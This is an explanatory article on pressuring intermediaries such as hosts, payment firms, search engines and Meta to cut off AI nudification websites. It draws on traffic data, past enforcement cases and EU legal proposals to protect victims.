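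Indicator had published similar counts before. Its *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, written in late 2025, used data from a service that detects which technologies a website runs on.

| | Late 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites examined | 10 | 10 |
| Sites using Cloudflare | 5 | 10 |
| Sites offering Google sign-in | 6 | 8 |

The samples are small and differ from one another, so the rise since late 2025 may partly reflect which sites happened to be popular. But the counts provide no evidence that publicity in 2025 or the approaching ban drove these companies away from the largest sites.

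Some of the companies have more power over a site than others. Cloudflare usually sits between a website and its visitors, delivering pages faster, absorbing attacks and hiding the address of the site's server. Without it, a site can still run, but it becomes slower and easier to attack, and investigators may find it easier to identify its host. Losing Google sign-in does less harm, because a site can let people register with an email address instead.

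Payment firms may matter more than one would expect from the number of paying customers, because subscriptions also pay for the computing power used to make free pictures. If card payments stopped, the operator could ask for cryptocurrency, but fewer people would go to that trouble, and the free pictures might become too expensive to offer.

Van Sparrentak also argues on moral grounds that whoever earns from online violence shares the blame for it. This argument is strongest for Meta, which chooses to sell advertising and can check what it sells, and weaker for a company that offers a sign-in button any website can add. The practical argument does not depend on blame, since pressuring a company can be useful even if it has done nothing wrong.

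### How much search engines could change

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue measured how people arrived at the ten most visited sites in its own sample.

| Route | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Direct, for example by typing the address | 52.4% |
| Ordinary search results | 25% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display advertisements | 2.7% |

If the sites in the audit follow a similar pattern, search engines account for about 1.6 million of the 6.3 million monthly visits from the EU. Removing the sites from search results would therefore not affect most visits at first. But some people who type an address directly will have learned it from a search engine, so the effect of removal should grow as old addresses stop working.

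The figure for search also leaves out people who reach the services indirectly. Offlimits found that Google's first results for one search term included websites that list and promote nudification services. Someone who finds such a list through a search and then clicks through to a service is counted as a visitor from another website. To have much effect, a search engine would have to remove the lists from its results as well as the services on them.

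Few visitors reach these sites directly through advertisements, so pressure on Meta may reduce traffic less than van Sparrentak hopes. The advertisements may still do disproportionate harm, because they can reach people who were not looking for such a tool, including teenagers.

### What happened after earlier attempts

Meta has tried to keep nudification services off its platforms, with limited success. It blocked searches for words such as "nudify", and in June 2025 it filed a lawsuit in Hong Kong against one provider, which it said had kept placing advertisements after Meta repeatedly removed them. AlgorithmWatch cited research by Indicator showing that the problem was still widespread afterwards. In December 2026, Mantzarlis and Shultz again found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the ten sites.

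Outsiders have trouble checking whether Meta's efforts improve. AlgorithmWatch complained that researchers who want data through the company's official tool must accept burdensome rules, some of which make it difficult to report the offending content. The Commission's request for information could make checking somewhat easier if the Commission publishes what it learns.

Cutting off a service that a site cannot easily replace has worked better. The largest website for sharing deepfake pornography closed in May 2025, after a company it relied on withdrew and the site lost data. But demand remained. The anonymous forum that Cui and colleagues studied was busy in early 2026, though nobody knows how many of its users came from the closed site.

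Payment firms have also forced a large website to change. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after reports that it carried videos of abuse. Within days, the site removed millions of videos from unverified users. The pressure worked because Pornhub belonged to a known company that wanted to stay in business, whereas an anonymous nudification site can close and reopen under a new name.

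Regulators have had some success with geographic blocks. In November 2025 Australia's online safety regulator formally warned a British company, which then blocked Australian visitors from several widely used nudification services. In that case, as with the site under Estonian law, there was a company that could be contacted.

These cases do not establish how long a typical site takes to return. A site that only has to change its address can probably return within hours, while a business that loses its data may never return. The cases suggest that one company withdrawing its service has the least effect where the site can easily find a substitute. Several companies should be more effective if they act together and act again when a site returns.

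Some parts of the trade are beyond the reach of all of them. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that at least two of the ten sites send photographs to a model the sites label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In a July article about AI Forensics' tests of image editors, The Next Web wrote that banning one app leaves its underlying model online, so someone else can build another app on it.

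### Proposals to make the pressure compulsory

So far, the companies that serve these sites have mostly acted voluntarily. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the EU legally require app stores, payment firms, hosts and the registrars that sell web addresses to check their customers, using the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law, together with liability for "failure to prevent" abuse. British law treats bribery this way: a company is liable for bribes paid on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. A payment firm would then have to show that it had looked for nudification sites among its customers, not just that it closed an account after a complaint.

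Their evidence comes from searches for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites. They found 50 members whom the sites depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members. "Associated" is a broad category, and only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were live at the time. Some of the other results were traces of content that may have disappeared or never existed.

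People can reach the tools through what the brief calls gateway sites, which display a person's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification app. The brief found 22 members on such sites. Gateway sites generate nothing themselves, so the AI Act's ban probably does not apply to them. Shultz and colleagues want the law to cover them.

They also found search results for 26 members that led to domains no longer in operation, for example because the authorities had seized them. They propose that search engines automatically remove all results for a seized domain. This modest request is easy to defend because an authority has already acted against the domain. Removing the results would do more to help the women whose names still appear beside them than to reduce the use of nudification tools, since the seized sites no longer work.

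A wider duty on intermediaries would have drawbacks. A payment firm that fears liability may overblock, dropping every business connected with sex, including those that sell lawful pictures of consenting adults. Payment firms also can't tell as easily as the provider what a website does with the photographs it receives. A duty to act on a regulator's published list of banned sites would be narrower and fairer than a duty to guess which sites are banned, but regulators would have to keep the list current as sites changed their names.
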